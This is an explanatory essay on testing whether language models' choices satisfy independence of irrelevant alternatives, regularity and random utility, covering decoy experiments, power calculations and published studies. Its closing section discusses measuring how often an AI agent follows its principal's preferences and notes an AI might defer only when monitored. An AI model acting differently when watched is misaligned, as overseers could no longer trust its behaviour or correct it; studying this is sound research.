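No human checked the materials. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Claude reviewed a sample of the similar labels and recomputed the main results from the raw data. A paraphrase that missed part of B's meaning should get a smaller share, which could help explain why Jev gave it only a third.

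A more basic limit is that the test involves classification rather than preference. Labels can help define one another, so if "card lost in the post" is added to the menu, "card arrival" may reasonably take on a narrower meaning. Some of the shifts from adding similar labels could therefore reflect a sensible rereading of the question. That explanation is much less plausible when the added label is an unrelated news topic, and it would not apply to a choice between two investments with stated returns and risks.

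Rajput and colleagues did not test regularity and list it as future work, but their results for unrelated labels suggest that Jev violates it. If C takes only 0.1% of the probability, A and B together have almost as much as before, so any sizeable change in their odds must make one of them more likely. Suppose A starts at 0.70 and B at 0.30. A shift of 0.20 nats towards A would raise A to about 0.74, and an equal shift towards B would raise B to about 0.34.

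## Testing regularity and random utility

Testing whether Jev violates regularity would take only one comparison per text, between A's probability with C on the menu and without it. The odds test compares A with B, and a change in either direction counts as a violation. A regularity test uses only A's probability, and only a rise when C is added counts, because regularity allows A's probability to fall by any amount.

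### Testing for a rise

Let p₁ be the share of n answers that choose A from the smaller menu, and p₂ the share that choose A from the larger one. Answers that choose C count towards n, although the odds test ignores them. The test statistic is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The experimenter rejects regularity at the 5% level if z is above 1.645. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, the number of answers needed per menu is

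n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

| A's probability, without and with C | Answers per menu |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.52 | 7,700 |
| 0.50 and 0.55 | 1,230 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 300 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 340 |

Detecting a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 takes about 2,460 calls for one pair under one wording. A five-point rise is easier to detect at 0.90 because sample shares vary less there.

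These numbers assume that the experimenter named A in advance, perhaps because C is a decoy designed to help A. If a rise in either A or B would count, each test should use the 2.5% level, and the requirement in the second row rises to about 1,560 answers. This is almost the same as the 1,570 needed to detect an odds shift of 0.2 nats, because a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 is a shift of about 0.2 nats if the model never picks C.

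### Why a pass is weak evidence

The more often the model picks C, the further the odds between A and B can move without violating regularity. Suppose A and B start at 0.50 each, and the model picks C with probability c once it is added. A's probability rises above 0.50 only if the log odds move towards A by more than ln(0.50/(0.50 − c)).

| C's share | Largest odds shift that regularity allows (nats) |
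|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 25% | 0.69 |
| 40% | 1.61 |

If the model picks C at least half the time, no change in the odds can violate regularity. The regularity test misses fewer changes in the odds when the model rarely picks the decoy.

A model can also pass because the sample is too small to detect a violation. If A is chosen in 50 of 100 answers from each menu, the estimated rise in its share is zero, but the one-sided 95% upper limit is nearly 12 percentage points. Reporting that limit is more informative than reporting a pass. The result also applies only to the temperature used, since a lower temperature can turn a pass into a violation.

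### The hiring study

An early test of regularity in language models used hiring decisions. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair recruiter and choose one candidate. The prompt named two qualifications and called them equally important. These were the candidates for a nursing job:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
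|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The decoy is worse than the target on both qualifications, but has more patient care experience than the competitor. Valkanova and Yordanov measured bias as the target's probability with the decoy minus its probability without the decoy, so any positive bias violates regularity. They repeated the test for a full-stack developer, a welder, a mechanical engineer, a social psychologist and a house cleaner. One qualification for the engineer and the psychologist was a university degree.

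They used all six orders of the candidates. GPT-3.5 returned the probabilities of its 100 most likely tokens, so they summed these for each label, renormalised, and averaged over the orders. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities, so they sampled 100 answers per order at temperature 1, for a total of 600 per condition. By the formula above, 600 answers are enough to detect a rise of about 7 percentage points from 0.50.

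Adding the decoy raised the target's probability for all six jobs with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4, the rise was significant (p < 0.01) for every job except mechanical engineer. Without the decoy, the two original candidates were close to a tie in most jobs, as their mirrored qualifications would suggest. In a few jobs, one candidate was already favored, which makes the size of the rise harder to compare, because a target that is already chosen 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points.

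The order of the options also had a large effect. When the nursing candidates were listed with the decoy first, the competitor second and the target third, GPT-4's probability of choosing the target was close to zero without the decoy and almost one with it. But in that order, adding the decoy also moves the target from second place to third and from label B to label C. As explained earlier, a preference for certain positions or labels that changes with the number of options can look like a decoy effect, and averaging over all six orders does not remove it.

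A second experiment makes that explanation much less likely. Valkanova and Yordanov gave the third candidate every possible combination of qualifications and measured the effect of each. Every menu had three candidates, so menu length can't explain differences between the results. The experiment showed the attraction effect. A third candidate who was worse than the target but not the competitor generally helped the target, and one who was worse than the competitor but not the target generally helped the competitor. A third candidate who was worse than both had little effect.

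The map also explains the mechanical engineer result. In the first experiment, the target had a PhD and the decoy a master's degree. Giving the decoy a PhD too significantly raised the target's probability. In jobs where both qualifications were years of experience, the effect was strongest when the decoy was worse than the target on both. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. For example, it was more likely to choose the target when a third candidate had 1 and 8 years of experience, which put the target in the middle of the range.

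Some of the third candidates were better than the target but had no work permit, so the recruiter could not hire them. These "phantom" decoys also tended to help the target, though less consistently. Strictly, regularity doesn't cover this case, because adding a phantom doesn't change which candidates the recruiter can hire.

Valkanova and Yordanov then tried to remove the bias. They added a long explanation of the decoy effect, with an example and advice on how to avoid it, and separately tried four descriptions of the recruiter's role. Neither change made a significant difference on average, but a comparison across only six jobs could easily miss a moderate improvement. The explanation did reduce or even reverse GPT-4's bias in the house cleaner and social psychologist jobs.

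One irrelevant detail, gender, affected GPT-3.5's choices. When Valkanova and Yordanov indicated gender with "his" or "her", the decoy helped the target mainly when the decoy and target had the same gender. GPT-4 showed no such pattern overall.

### What newer models do

Later studies have mostly measured something other than the target's own probability, but some of their results still bear on regularity. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both of the original two and reported how far the odds moved. If the original two were evenly matched, an odds shift of D nats violates regularity whenever the third portfolio's share is below

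(1 − exp(−D))/2

For Gemma 4 31B, the average score implied a shift of 2.73 nats. When the other two portfolios are nearly tied, a shift that large violates regularity unless Gemma chooses the third portfolio more than 47% of the time. Gemma responds so strongly to value that it should choose a portfolio worth two percentage points of return less than the others only 2–3% of the time, so it almost certainly violates regularity in these cases.

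Llama 3.1 8B violates IIA, but its average shift is probably too small to violate regularity. The implied shift of 0.16 nats violates regularity only if the third portfolio's share is below 7%. Llama responds so weakly to value that even a portfolio worth ten points less should have a share of about 25%.

The direction of the effect varies more between studies. Xie and colleagues found both attraction and repulsion in the probabilities that GPT models stated. Repulsion also violates regularity, because it raises the competitor's probability instead of the target's. Rajput and colleagues found that adding similar labels took probability from the option they resembled, which regularity allows, while adding unrelated labels probably caused violations in both directions. In the family question from *Measuring the Machine*, the added answer was the opposite of the one that gained probability.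 So a violation in a newer model is not necessarily the human-like attraction effect found in the hiring study.

### When regularity is not enough

Regularity guarantees random utility with three options in total, but not with four. Suppose A has these probabilities:

| Menu | P(A) |
|---|---|
| A, B | 0.50 |
| A, B, C | 0.30 |
| A, B, D | 0.30 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.05 |

Suppose a model chooses A 50% of the time from {A, B}, 30% from {A, B, C}, 30% from {A, B, D}, and 5% from {A, B, C, D}. These figures satisfy regularity because A's probability falls whenever an option is added. But no random utility model can produce them, because such a model draws a ranking from a fixed distribution and picks the highest-ranked option available. A would have to rank above B in 50% of the rankings and above both B and C in 30%, so it would rank above B but below C in 20%. By the same reasoning, it would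 rank above B but below D in 20%. These two groups may overlap, so together they cover at most 40% of the rankings. A would therefore rank above all three rivals in at least 10% of the rankings, but the model chooses A from the full menu only 5% of the time.

Choices among A, B, C and D can satisfy regularity in every menu and still not fit any random utility model. For example, each option can have probability 0.50 in every pair. In menus of three that include A, A can have 0.30 and its rivals 0.35 each. When A is absent, B, C and D can have a third each. In the full menu, A can have 0.05, B 0.31, and C and D 0.32 each. No option's probability rises as the menu grows.

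The inequality that fails here is one of a family named after Block and Marschak. For an option x and a menu M that contains it, take A's role for x and compute

sum over every menu E that includes all of M of (−1)^k × P(x in E)

where k is the number of options in E that are not in M. In an urn, this sum is the share of rankings that put x above everything else in M and below everything outside it, so it can't be negative. For A and the menu {A, B}, the sum is

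0.50 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.05 = −0.05

An urn would have to put C and D above A, and A above B, in minus 5% of its rankings.

With three options, the only inequalities that go beyond regularity concern the share of rankings that put an option last. For A, that share is

1 − P(A in {A, B}) − P(A in {A, C}) + P(A in {A, B, C})

Since the probabilities in each menu add up to 1, this equals the fall in B's probability when C is added to {A, B}, plus the fall in C's probability when B is added to {A, C}. Under regularity, neither fall can be negative, so the inequality holds.

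Block and Marschak proved that every random utility chooser satisfies these inequalities. Falmagne proved the converse in 1978 for data that cover every possible menu, according to *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026).

Testing a single inequality is only a little harder than testing regularity. In the example, the experimenter needs about 1,770 answers for each of the four menus, or about 7,100 calls in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the failure at the 5% level. A five-point violation of regularity takes 2,460 calls to detect, mainly because that test uses half as many menus.

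### Tests that use only pairs

Random utility also restricts choices between two options. Any ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the probabilities of these three choices can't add up to more than 2.

Song and colleagues tested this restriction in their experiment with gambles and found substantial evidence against random utility in only ten of 300 tests. Passing is not trivial, because with five options only about 5% of all possible combinations of pair probabilities are consistent with random utility. But each test had only 20 answers per pair, and pairs alone can't reveal a decoy effect, because no pair contains another. Song and colleagues list testing regularity and random utility on larger menus as future work.

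*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) seems at first to contradict the earlier findings. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They rejected what they call random utility models for nearly every language model and task, even with the prompt and order held fixed.

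The term "random utility" is sometimes used more narrowly, for a chooser that gives each option a fixed score and adds independent noise. In the general model, the chooser draws a ranking at random from a set that can include conflicting rankings. If ABC, BCA and CAB are equally likely, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3 each. The majority choices form a cycle, but the three probabilities add up to 2, the most that random utility allows.

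Chawla and colleagues prefer to explain the choices with a mixture of several noisy rankings, which is itself an urn. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, populations and half-lives, but the jokes needed about three. These results are evidence against a single stable ranking, but not against random utility as defined here.

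### Distance from random utility

Checking the Block–Marschak inequalities one by one is impractical for large sets of options. With 18 options there are about 2.4 million inequalities, and a single one can add and subtract the probabilities from 131,072 menus. Sampling noise would swamp most of these sums, and an experiment is unlikely to cover every menu.

The alternative is to measure how far the choice probabilities are from the closest ones a random-utility model could produce. Such a model draws a ranking of the options at random for each choice, then picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. We put the measured probabilities from every menu into one long list. A chooser with one fixed ranking always picks the same option from a given menu, so each ranking corresponds to a list of zeros and ones. A random-utility model produces an average of these lists, weighted by the probability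 of drawing each ranking. The set of all such averages is a many-sided solid called the random-utility polytope, and its corners are the lists for the individual rankings.

The distance is measured in the usual geometric way, by squaring the differences between the observed list and the closest list in the polytope, adding them up and taking the square root. Suppose we have only two menus, with the probabilities from the first section that violate regularity:

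| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, observed | 0.500 | 0.500 | – |
| Two options, nearest urn | 0.534 | 0.466 | – |
| Three options, observed | 0.580 | 0.320 | 0.100 |
| Three options, nearest urn | 0.534 | 0.343 | 0.123 |

The nearest random utility model gives A the same probability in both menus, higher than observed in the smaller menu and lower than observed in the larger one. Its distance from the observed choice probabilities is 0.074.

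Finding the random utility model closest to the observed data is hard when there are many options, because 18 options have about 6.4 quadrillion rankings. Chang and colleagues avoid listing them. Their program treats the choice probabilities for any missing menus as unknowns and searches for values that satisfy all the Block–Marschak inequalities while staying as close as possible to the data. This reduces the problem to about 2.4 million numbers, which an ordinary graphics card can handle.

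Even a perfect random utility chooser will usually have a distance above zero, because sampling noise pushes the observed shares out of the polytope. Chang and colleagues use a bootstrap test to allow for this:

1. Resample the answers to get a new list of shares, and subtract the original list. The difference is a simulated sample of the noise.
2. Multiply the noise by a factor k, which is the sixth root of the sample size, and add it to the original list.
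3. Measure how much the distance grows.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the distance grows by at least k times the original distance.

If noise alone could easily produce the original distance, many repetitions will exceed it and the p-value will be large. Resampling the answers and looking at the spread of the distances would not work, because the resampled answers would centre on the observed violation instead of on a chooser with no violation.

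### Eighteen watches

Chang and colleagues applied the test to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they picked because both were capable and cheap. They prompted each model to choose one Apple Watch to buy for itself and to reply with only the watch's number. Each option included details such as the series, size, colour, strap and price.

The test used 8,807 menus drawn from 18 watches: all 153 pairs, all 816 sets of three, and a random 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each model answered every menu 2,000 times, with the watches shuffled each time, which gave 17.6 million answers per model.

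| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 13.39 | 7.22 |
| 95% confidence interval | 11.94 to 14.84 | 5.45 to 8.99 |
| Typical distance per menu | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Sampling noise per menu | 0.015 | 0.019 |

None of the 10,000 bootstrap repetitions for either model gave a distance as large as the observed one, so the p-values were 0.000. The test took about two minutes per model, while the older methods had not finished after 24 hours.

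The third row divides the distance by √8,807 (about 94), which is the right conversion if the reported distance is the square root of the summed squares rather than the sum itself. The intervals confirm that it is the square root, because Chang and colleagues construct them from the unsquared distance between the resampled and original lists.

Moving 10 percentage points of probability from one watch to another in a menu changes its list by 0.14, and moving about 5 points changes it by 0.08. GPT-6 Luna's distance of 0.14 from the nearest urn is therefore about what it would be if 10 points had moved between two watches in every menu. The true differences are probably larger in some menus and smaller in others.

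The last row estimates the sampling noise in the whole list from the half-widths of the confidence intervals. A random utility chooser's true probabilities lie inside the polytope, so its measured distance is very unlikely to exceed this noise. GPT-6 Luna's distance is about nine times the noise and DeepSeek's is about four times, so the rejection doesn't depend on the details of the bootstrap.

The two confidence intervals don't overlap, and Chang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek deviates less from random utility than GPT-6 Luna, with the difference significant at the 10% level. But DeepSeek also seems to choose more randomly. The noise in a menu's shares depends on how often two answers to the same menu differ, and the interval widths imply that they differ about 71% of the time for DeepSeek and 48% for GPT-6 Luna.

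Random picking reduces the distance because a chooser that picks every option equally often fits an urn perfectly. If a model replaced half its answers with random picks, its distance would fall by at least half. DeepSeek's lower distance may therefore come partly from weaker preferences. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B had the best IIA score in Buchanan and Foster's study because it responded weakly to the portfolios.

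### What the rejection leaves open

Rejecting random utility rules out some explanations. A similarity effect and a model that alternates between several rankings are both consistent with random utility, so neither can explain the result. A fixed habit of choosing the first watch can't explain it either, because in any given order that habit amounts to following a ranking, and averaging over orders preserves random utility.

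A position bias that changes with the length of the menu could produce a regularity violation without any decoy effect. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that the probabilities of several models shifted towards earlier options as the list grew, even when the numbering ran backwards. Suppose a model chooses purely on merit from pairs, and never picks a certain watch on merit. If it takes the first watch half the time from menus of ten, and otherwise chooses on merit, the unwanted watch will get 5% of the choices when those menus are shuffled, up from zero in pairs.

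Economic theory offers other possible explanations, and *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) reviews several of them. A chooser might consider only some of the options, need effort to process information, or judge each option's value relative to the others on the menu. Each of these behaviors can violate regularity. A chooser that balances the value of its choices against the effort of making them precisely can satisfy regularity and still fail the Block–Marschak inequalities. The distance alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations or to determine whether regularity failed.

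The test also assumes that the urn stays the same across all 17.6 million calls. If the model or its settings changed partway through, the distance could be above zero because some menus came mostly before the change and others mostly after. The result also covers only one kind of product and one style of prompt, which Chang and colleagues used mainly to demonstrate their algorithm.

The same data could narrow down the cause. Every pair of watches appears in 16 menus of three, each with a different third watch, allowing 4,896 direct checks of regularity. With 2,000 answers per menu, each check could detect a rise of about 4 points, before any correction for the number of tests. Comparing the 16 menus would separate the effect of a particular third watch from the effect of a longer list, as the map of decoys did in the hiring study.

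## Deciding what counts as a violation

The tests described so far can produce different results from the same answers, so a report that a model "violates IIA" means little unless it specifies the standard used. There are at least five such standards, and a violation of each counts against a different claim about the model.

| Standard | What the experimenter shows | Claim it counts against |
|---|---|---|
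| Any change | The odds of A against B differ at all between the menus | Probabilities from different menus are exactly comparable |
| Beyond noise | The odds differ by more than noise explains | Probabilities from different menus are comparable in practice |
| Beyond placebo edits | Adding C moves the odds further than adding a neutral sentence does | The intensity of the preference for A over B is stable across menus |
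| Regularity violation | Adding C makes A or B more likely | A single random utility model explains the choices |
| Top-choice flip | Adding C makes A and B swap places | The decision between A and B is stable |

The first two standards matter most to users who rely directly on the probabilities, such as a bank that compares a score from a short list of topics with one from a longer list. The third standard concerns preference, because it excludes the effect of extra text.

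Each of the first three standards is harder to meet than the one before, but the last two don't simply continue the series. Here are three hypothetical choosers:

| A and B alone | A, B and C | Odds shift (nats) | Regularity | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.30, 0.00 | −0.54 | Violated | No |
| 0.52, 0.48 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | −0.49 | Satisfied | Yes |
| 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505, 0.00 | −0.04 | Violated | Yes |

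The third chooser violates regularity and changes its favourite, although the odds between A and B have hardly moved. Whether adding C flips the favourite depends on how close A and B were at the start as well as on the effect of C, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without a description of the pairs.

To count as a violation, a flip also has to be a swap between A and B. If C becomes the favourite, that doesn't violate IIA, as with the diner who switches from fish to chicken. prefgraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for a software package that analyses choices, likewise counts a violation only when a third option reverses the preference between two others. Its counts range from 2 in a task about alerts to 15 in a task about jobs. To compare the tasks, we would also need to know how many chances each one offered for a reversal and how many of the pairs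 were near-ties.

### Fixing a minimum size in advance

Almost any language model violates IIA by the first standard. Adding C changes the prompt, so an experimenter who reads exact probabilities will find a difference in some decimal place, and one who samples answers will find a statistically significant difference once the sample is large enough.

Kev-4B scores each option separately and has no run-to-run noise, but its log odds still shifted by 0.01 to 0.03 nats when Rajput and colleagues tested it. The shift may come from their smoothing, which adds 0.005 to each probability. Suppose A has a probability of 0.90 and B has 0.10, and adding C halves both. The true odds of A over B stay at 9 to 1, but the smoothed log odds fall from 2.15 to 2.11 nats.

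A difference should count as a violation only if it reaches a minimum size, because exact tests can detect disagreements too small to matter in practice. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) report the size of each disagreement for this reason in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, which tests whether models put consistent dollar values on things.

The minimum shift that counts as a violation has to be set before the results are known, because anyone who has seen them can pick a minimum that gives almost any verdict. In the two main datasets, Jev's odds shifted by 0.20 to 0.23 nats when Rajput and colleagues added an unrelated label and by 0.43 to 0.52 when they added a paraphrase. Both shifts would be violations with a minimum of 0.15 nats, only the paraphrase shift with 0.30, and neither with 0.60. For their test of separate yes/no questions, Rajput and colleagues decided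 in advance that the shift had to stay below 0.10 nats with every added option. Under the same limit, Kev-4B would pass and Jev's ordinary list answers would fail.

A shift can be "beyond noise" in two senses. It can be nonzero after the experimenter removes the noise, which is what Rajput and colleagues tested, or it can be larger than the difference a user would see by making the same call twice. The first sense also needs a minimum size, because an experimenter with enough data will eventually detect any shift. Jev violates IIA in both senses, but only narrowly in the second when the added label is unrelated. That shift was 1.2 to 1.4 times the noise, so a user who made one call per menu could not tell it from noise.

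For the third standard, the experimenter needs to know how much harmless edits change the model's choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) makes a similar comparison, though not with menus. Llama 3.3 70B compared pairs of countries on six traits, such as beauty and democracy, in five settings, including a news article and a school. Rewording the question made a significant difference in 3 of 30 combinations of setting and trait, when chance would produce one or two. With the new wording, changing the setting made a significant difference in 31 of 60 comparisons. A menu experiment could compare the effect of C with the effect of rewording in the same way.

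The unrelated yes/no questions in Rajput and colleagues' study had almost no effect on Jev's choices. They are a poor substitute for placebo edits, though, because Jev may process each question separately, which would leave the input for the original question unchanged.

### Three reports of violations

Published reports vary a lot in their controls. Upadhyay (2026) reported in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* that four small open-weight models violated IIA at rates of 30% to 59% when recommending films. In *Measuring the Machine*, removing a rarely chosen answer from the survey question about family shifted the log-odds between two others by about 0.9 nats. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) asked five models to rank the answers to exam questions, with and without one of the answers.

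| | Film recommendation | Survey example | Ranking study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | None mentioned in the abstract | No need to sample, because it uses probabilities | None reported |
| Order controls | None mentioned in the abstract | None described | Measured position bias, but in a separate test |
| Wording controls | None mentioned in the abstract | 6–20 paraphrases per question in the benchmark, but perhaps not in this example | Varied only the option labels, in a separate test |

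#### Film recommendation

Upadhyay built the recommendation scenarios from MovieLens-100K, a collection of film ratings, and tested four axioms, including transitivity, Sen's alpha and Sen's beta. Transitivity rules out cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Sen's alpha requires that a film chosen from a long list also be chosen from any shorter version of that list that still contains it. This is the fish-and-steak rule applied to removing options rather than adding them. Sen's beta concerns options that tie for best. Violation rates were 37% to 65% for Sen's alpha, 5% to 13% for transitivity and 4% to 6% for Sen's beta.

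The abstract does not define an IIA violation. If a violation means that two films swapped places, a model that picked at random would have a violation rate of 50%. Some of the reported rates are above 50% and some are below.

Random variation alone could produce many of these violations. Suppose a model has a stable 80/20 preference between two films and never picks a third. If it chooses once with the third film on the menu and once without it, its two answers will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even if the third film has no effect. prefgraph's *LLM Prompt Consistency* warns about 80/20 preferences for this reason and recommends repeating identical menus to estimate the choice probabilities.

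The same page also suggests running the test at temperature zero and treating any violations that vanish as sampling artefacts. That inference is unreliable because greedy decoding can also hide real shifts.

Upadhyay's transitivity results are some evidence that the violations are more than noise. If a model picked the better of any two films 90% of the time, its answers to three pairs would form a cycle 9% of the time, which is within the range Upadhyay reports. The same amount of noise would make answers to two menus disagree only 18% of the time, well below the lowest reported rate of IIA violations. Upadhyay emphasises this contrast between choosing from pairs and choosing from larger sets.

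But longer lists may make answers noisier and more sensitive to order. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) describes how reversing the order of the candidates can substantially change a model's ranking. The rates in Upadhyay's abstract suggest that recommendations from lists are unstable, but without repeats and order controls they don't show how much of the instability comes from the added film.

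#### The survey example

The survey example violates both IIA and regularity, but the top choice doesn't change, since "very important" is the favourite both times. Averaging over paraphrases can't explain the regularity violation if each paraphrase had the same weight in both menus.

The benchmark scored each answer by how likely the model was to give it after the question, then rescaled the scores to add up to 100%. If the prompt contained only the question, dropping one answer would rescale the others equally and leave their odds relative to each other unchanged. So a shift this large is possible only if the prompt also listed the answers.

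The example is weak evidence about current models. The thesis describes only what a model "might" do, and the work dates from 2022 and used Google's LaMDA and PaLM, which are no longer available. The prompt's wording could also affect the result. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight versions of the prompt produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of the World Values Survey questions tested.

#### The ranking study

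Zhao and colleagues tested five models on 1,140 multiple-choice questions at a temperature of zero. They rated how similar the order of three answers ranked alone was to their order when the fourth answer was included, with 100 meaning no change. The models scored 50 to 66 when the answer left out was the correct one and 65 to 81 when it was a wrong one.

In the same study, replacing the letters A to D with numerals serves as a rough placebo. It gave similarities of 87 to 93, so removing an answer seems to have changed the rankings more than relabelling did. The comparison is approximate because one swap lowers the score more in a list of three than in a list of four.

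Removing an answer from the list also moves the later ones up, so position bias could account for part of the difference. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues found that reversing the order of a pair of answers changed the preference 17% to 33% of the time.

The scores should also be compared with chance. The formula divides the number of edits by twice the length of the list, which suggests that an edit means inserting or deleting one item. If so, two random orders of three answers would average a similarity of 67. All five models scored below that when the correct answer was missing, and a model may have no stable order when it has only wrong answers to rank. The study was an early sign that rankings depend on the list, but it did not isolate the effect of the added option.

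### Was the added option irrelevant?

IIA assumes that adding C gives the chooser no new information about A and B. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a man who walks into a modest restaurant in a strange city. The waiter offers salmon or steak, and the man orders salmon because he doubts that the kitchen can cook a good steak. The waiter then mentions that there are also snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak because a kitchen that serves them is probably a good one.

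This breaks the fish-and-steak rule, although the man's tastes have not changed and his reasoning is sound. The economist Amartya Sen generalized this argument in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). Someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea might decline if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, having learned from the second offer what kind of household it is. For Sen, we can't tell whether choices from different menus are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to achieve and what they learn from the menu.

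All three reports are open to this objection. In the survey, dropping "not at all important" makes "not very important" the most negative option, so it may reasonably take on a stronger meaning. An extra film may suggest what the user is in the mood for. In the ranking study, removing the correct answer turns an exam question into a request to rank wrong answers.

The usual reply is that a dominated or off-topic option should carry little information about the other options. Buchanan and Foster's prompts state each portfolio's return and risk, and adding a worse third portfolio doesn't change those numbers. It is also hard to see why adding a news topic to the list would change whether a bank customer's message is about "card arrival".

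The reply is mostly right, but being worse than another option isn't enough to make an option uninformative. *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, an online essay, gives an example with three bets:

- A pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2.
- B pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1.
- C pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173.

Offered A and B, the author chooses A because B seems to have just under a 25% chance of winning. C is worse than B because it wins only when B does and pays less. But adding C gives the author an excellent reason to switch from A to B, because C suggests the factors, which are easy to check and show that B will win. Portfolios with stated returns and risks are safer test material because their value doesn't depend on a fact that C could reveal.

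### Giving both menus the same information

A reply to the essay proposes a test that works well for language models. The chooser first reads about all three options and then receives either the smaller or the larger menu. If C affected the choice only through the information it gave, the odds of A against B should be the same for both menus.

An experimenter can run this as three conditions:

1. Describe A and B, and offer both.
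2. Describe A, B and C, and say that only A and B are available.
3. Describe A, B and C, and offer all three.

Suppose the log odds in the three conditions are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.55 nats. The total shift is 0.35 nats, of which 0.30 appeared when the model read about C and only 0.05 when C became available. An ordinary IIA test compares only the first and third conditions, so it can't separate these effects.

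Irrelevant text can influence choices, so a shift that disappears when both menus contain the same information does not prove sensible learning. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) examines how passive exposure to text can steer models' decisions, including choices between products. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models and found that cues attached to earlier items shifted choices on a later, neutral question. Sensitivity to context remained high in frontier models, and reasoning before answering sometimes increased it. The effect of phantom decoys in the hiring study is similar evidence, since candidates whom the recruiter could not hire still tended to make the target more likely to be chosen.

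The experimenter therefore has to decide whether the information should matter. A diner who sees snails on the menu has good reason to trust the kitchen, but an investor who sees a bad portfolio has no reason to change their mind about two others with stated returns. A placebo sentence in the first condition, as described earlier, helps separate the effect of reading about C from the effect of reading any extra sentence.

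A shift that remains isn't always a mistake either. Another of Sen's examples is a polite guest who won't take the last apple from a basket but will take one when there are two. The guest knows just as much about apples in both cases, but the social meaning of taking one depends on what is available. This explanation is plausible for apples at a dinner party but much less so for an investment or a bank query.

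*Choice via AI* (2026) considers a third possibility, that the AI has one fixed preference but misinterprets some menus. It proves that a set of recommendations could arise this way exactly when it satisfies a single condition, similar to a ban on cycles. When the condition holds, misreading alone can account for the apparent mistakes. Clearer option descriptions might fix a misreading, but they would not fix an unstable preference.

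### Evidence against a stable utility

Researchers often treat inconsistent choices as evidence that a model has no stable utility, or fixed set of values for the options. Ford and colleagues reach this conclusion by asking about prices, without adding options to a menu. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In separate calls, they asked what price change would make the person indifferent between two offers. If one flight is worth $300 to the person and another $240, and both cost the same, that price change should be $60.

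The answers disagreed persistently, especially between the two kinds of question. Ford and colleagues distinguish this disagreement from random variation by averaging repeated calls, which reduces noise but not real discrepancies. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the judgments.

An IIA violation rules out fixed Luce strengths but not every random utility model. The ranking of the options may also be stable when the intensity of preference is not, as Buchanan and Foster argue for portfolios.

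### Separating an AI's utility from its principal's

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, puts violations to the opposite use, as the data that reveal a hidden utility. An AI agent chooses on behalf of a person, its principal. With some probability, which Suleymanov calls compliance, it follows the principal's Luce strengths. Otherwise it follows Luce strengths of its own:

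P(A) = compliance × (principal's P(A)) + (1 − compliance) × (AI's own P(A))

Suleymanov proves that such an agent satisfies IIA only if compliance is 0 or 1, or if the two sets of strengths are proportional. So a violation means the AI has different preferences from its principal and follows the principal only part of the time.

If the experimenter can observe the principal's choices too, the size of the violation reveals how often. Let P be the AI's choice probabilities and H the principal's, with subscript 2 for the smaller menu and 3 for the larger one. Then

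own instability = P₃(A) × P₂(B) − P₃(B) × P₂(A)

composite instability = P₃(A) × H₂(B) + H₃(A) × P₂(B) − P₂(A) × H₃(B) − H₂(A) × P₃(B)

compliance = own instability / composite instability

The own instability is zero when the AI's odds are the same in both menus. Suleymanov's worked example has these probabilities:

| | A and B alone | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 3/5, 2/5 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
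| AI | 7/15, 8/15 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The own instability is 1/45 and the composite instability is 2/45, so compliance is 1/2. We can recover the AI's own choice probabilities for the larger menu by subtracting half of the principal's probabilities from the AI's observed ones and doubling the result, which gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The AI's own preferences are the reverse of its principal's, although it appears indifferent in its observed choices from that menu.

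If we observe only the AI's choices and there are at least four options, we can generally still recover both sets of strengths, but we can't tell which set is the AI's and which is its principal's. An AI that follows its principal three quarters of the time looks the same as one that does so a quarter of the time. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in the field, since an AI might defer to its principal only when monitored.

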